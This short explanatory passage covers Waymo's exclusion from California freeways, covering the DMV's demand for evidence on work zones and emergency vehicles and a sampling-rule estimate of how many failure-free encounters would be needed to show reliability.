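Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, for freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles, and that it has set no timetable. By the sampling rule, it would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000. Waymo's driverless cars can't collect those encounters while they are off the freeways. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists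 at the wheel, but KQED describes California's order as covering testing too. Much of the evidence may therefore have to come from other states or from simulation.
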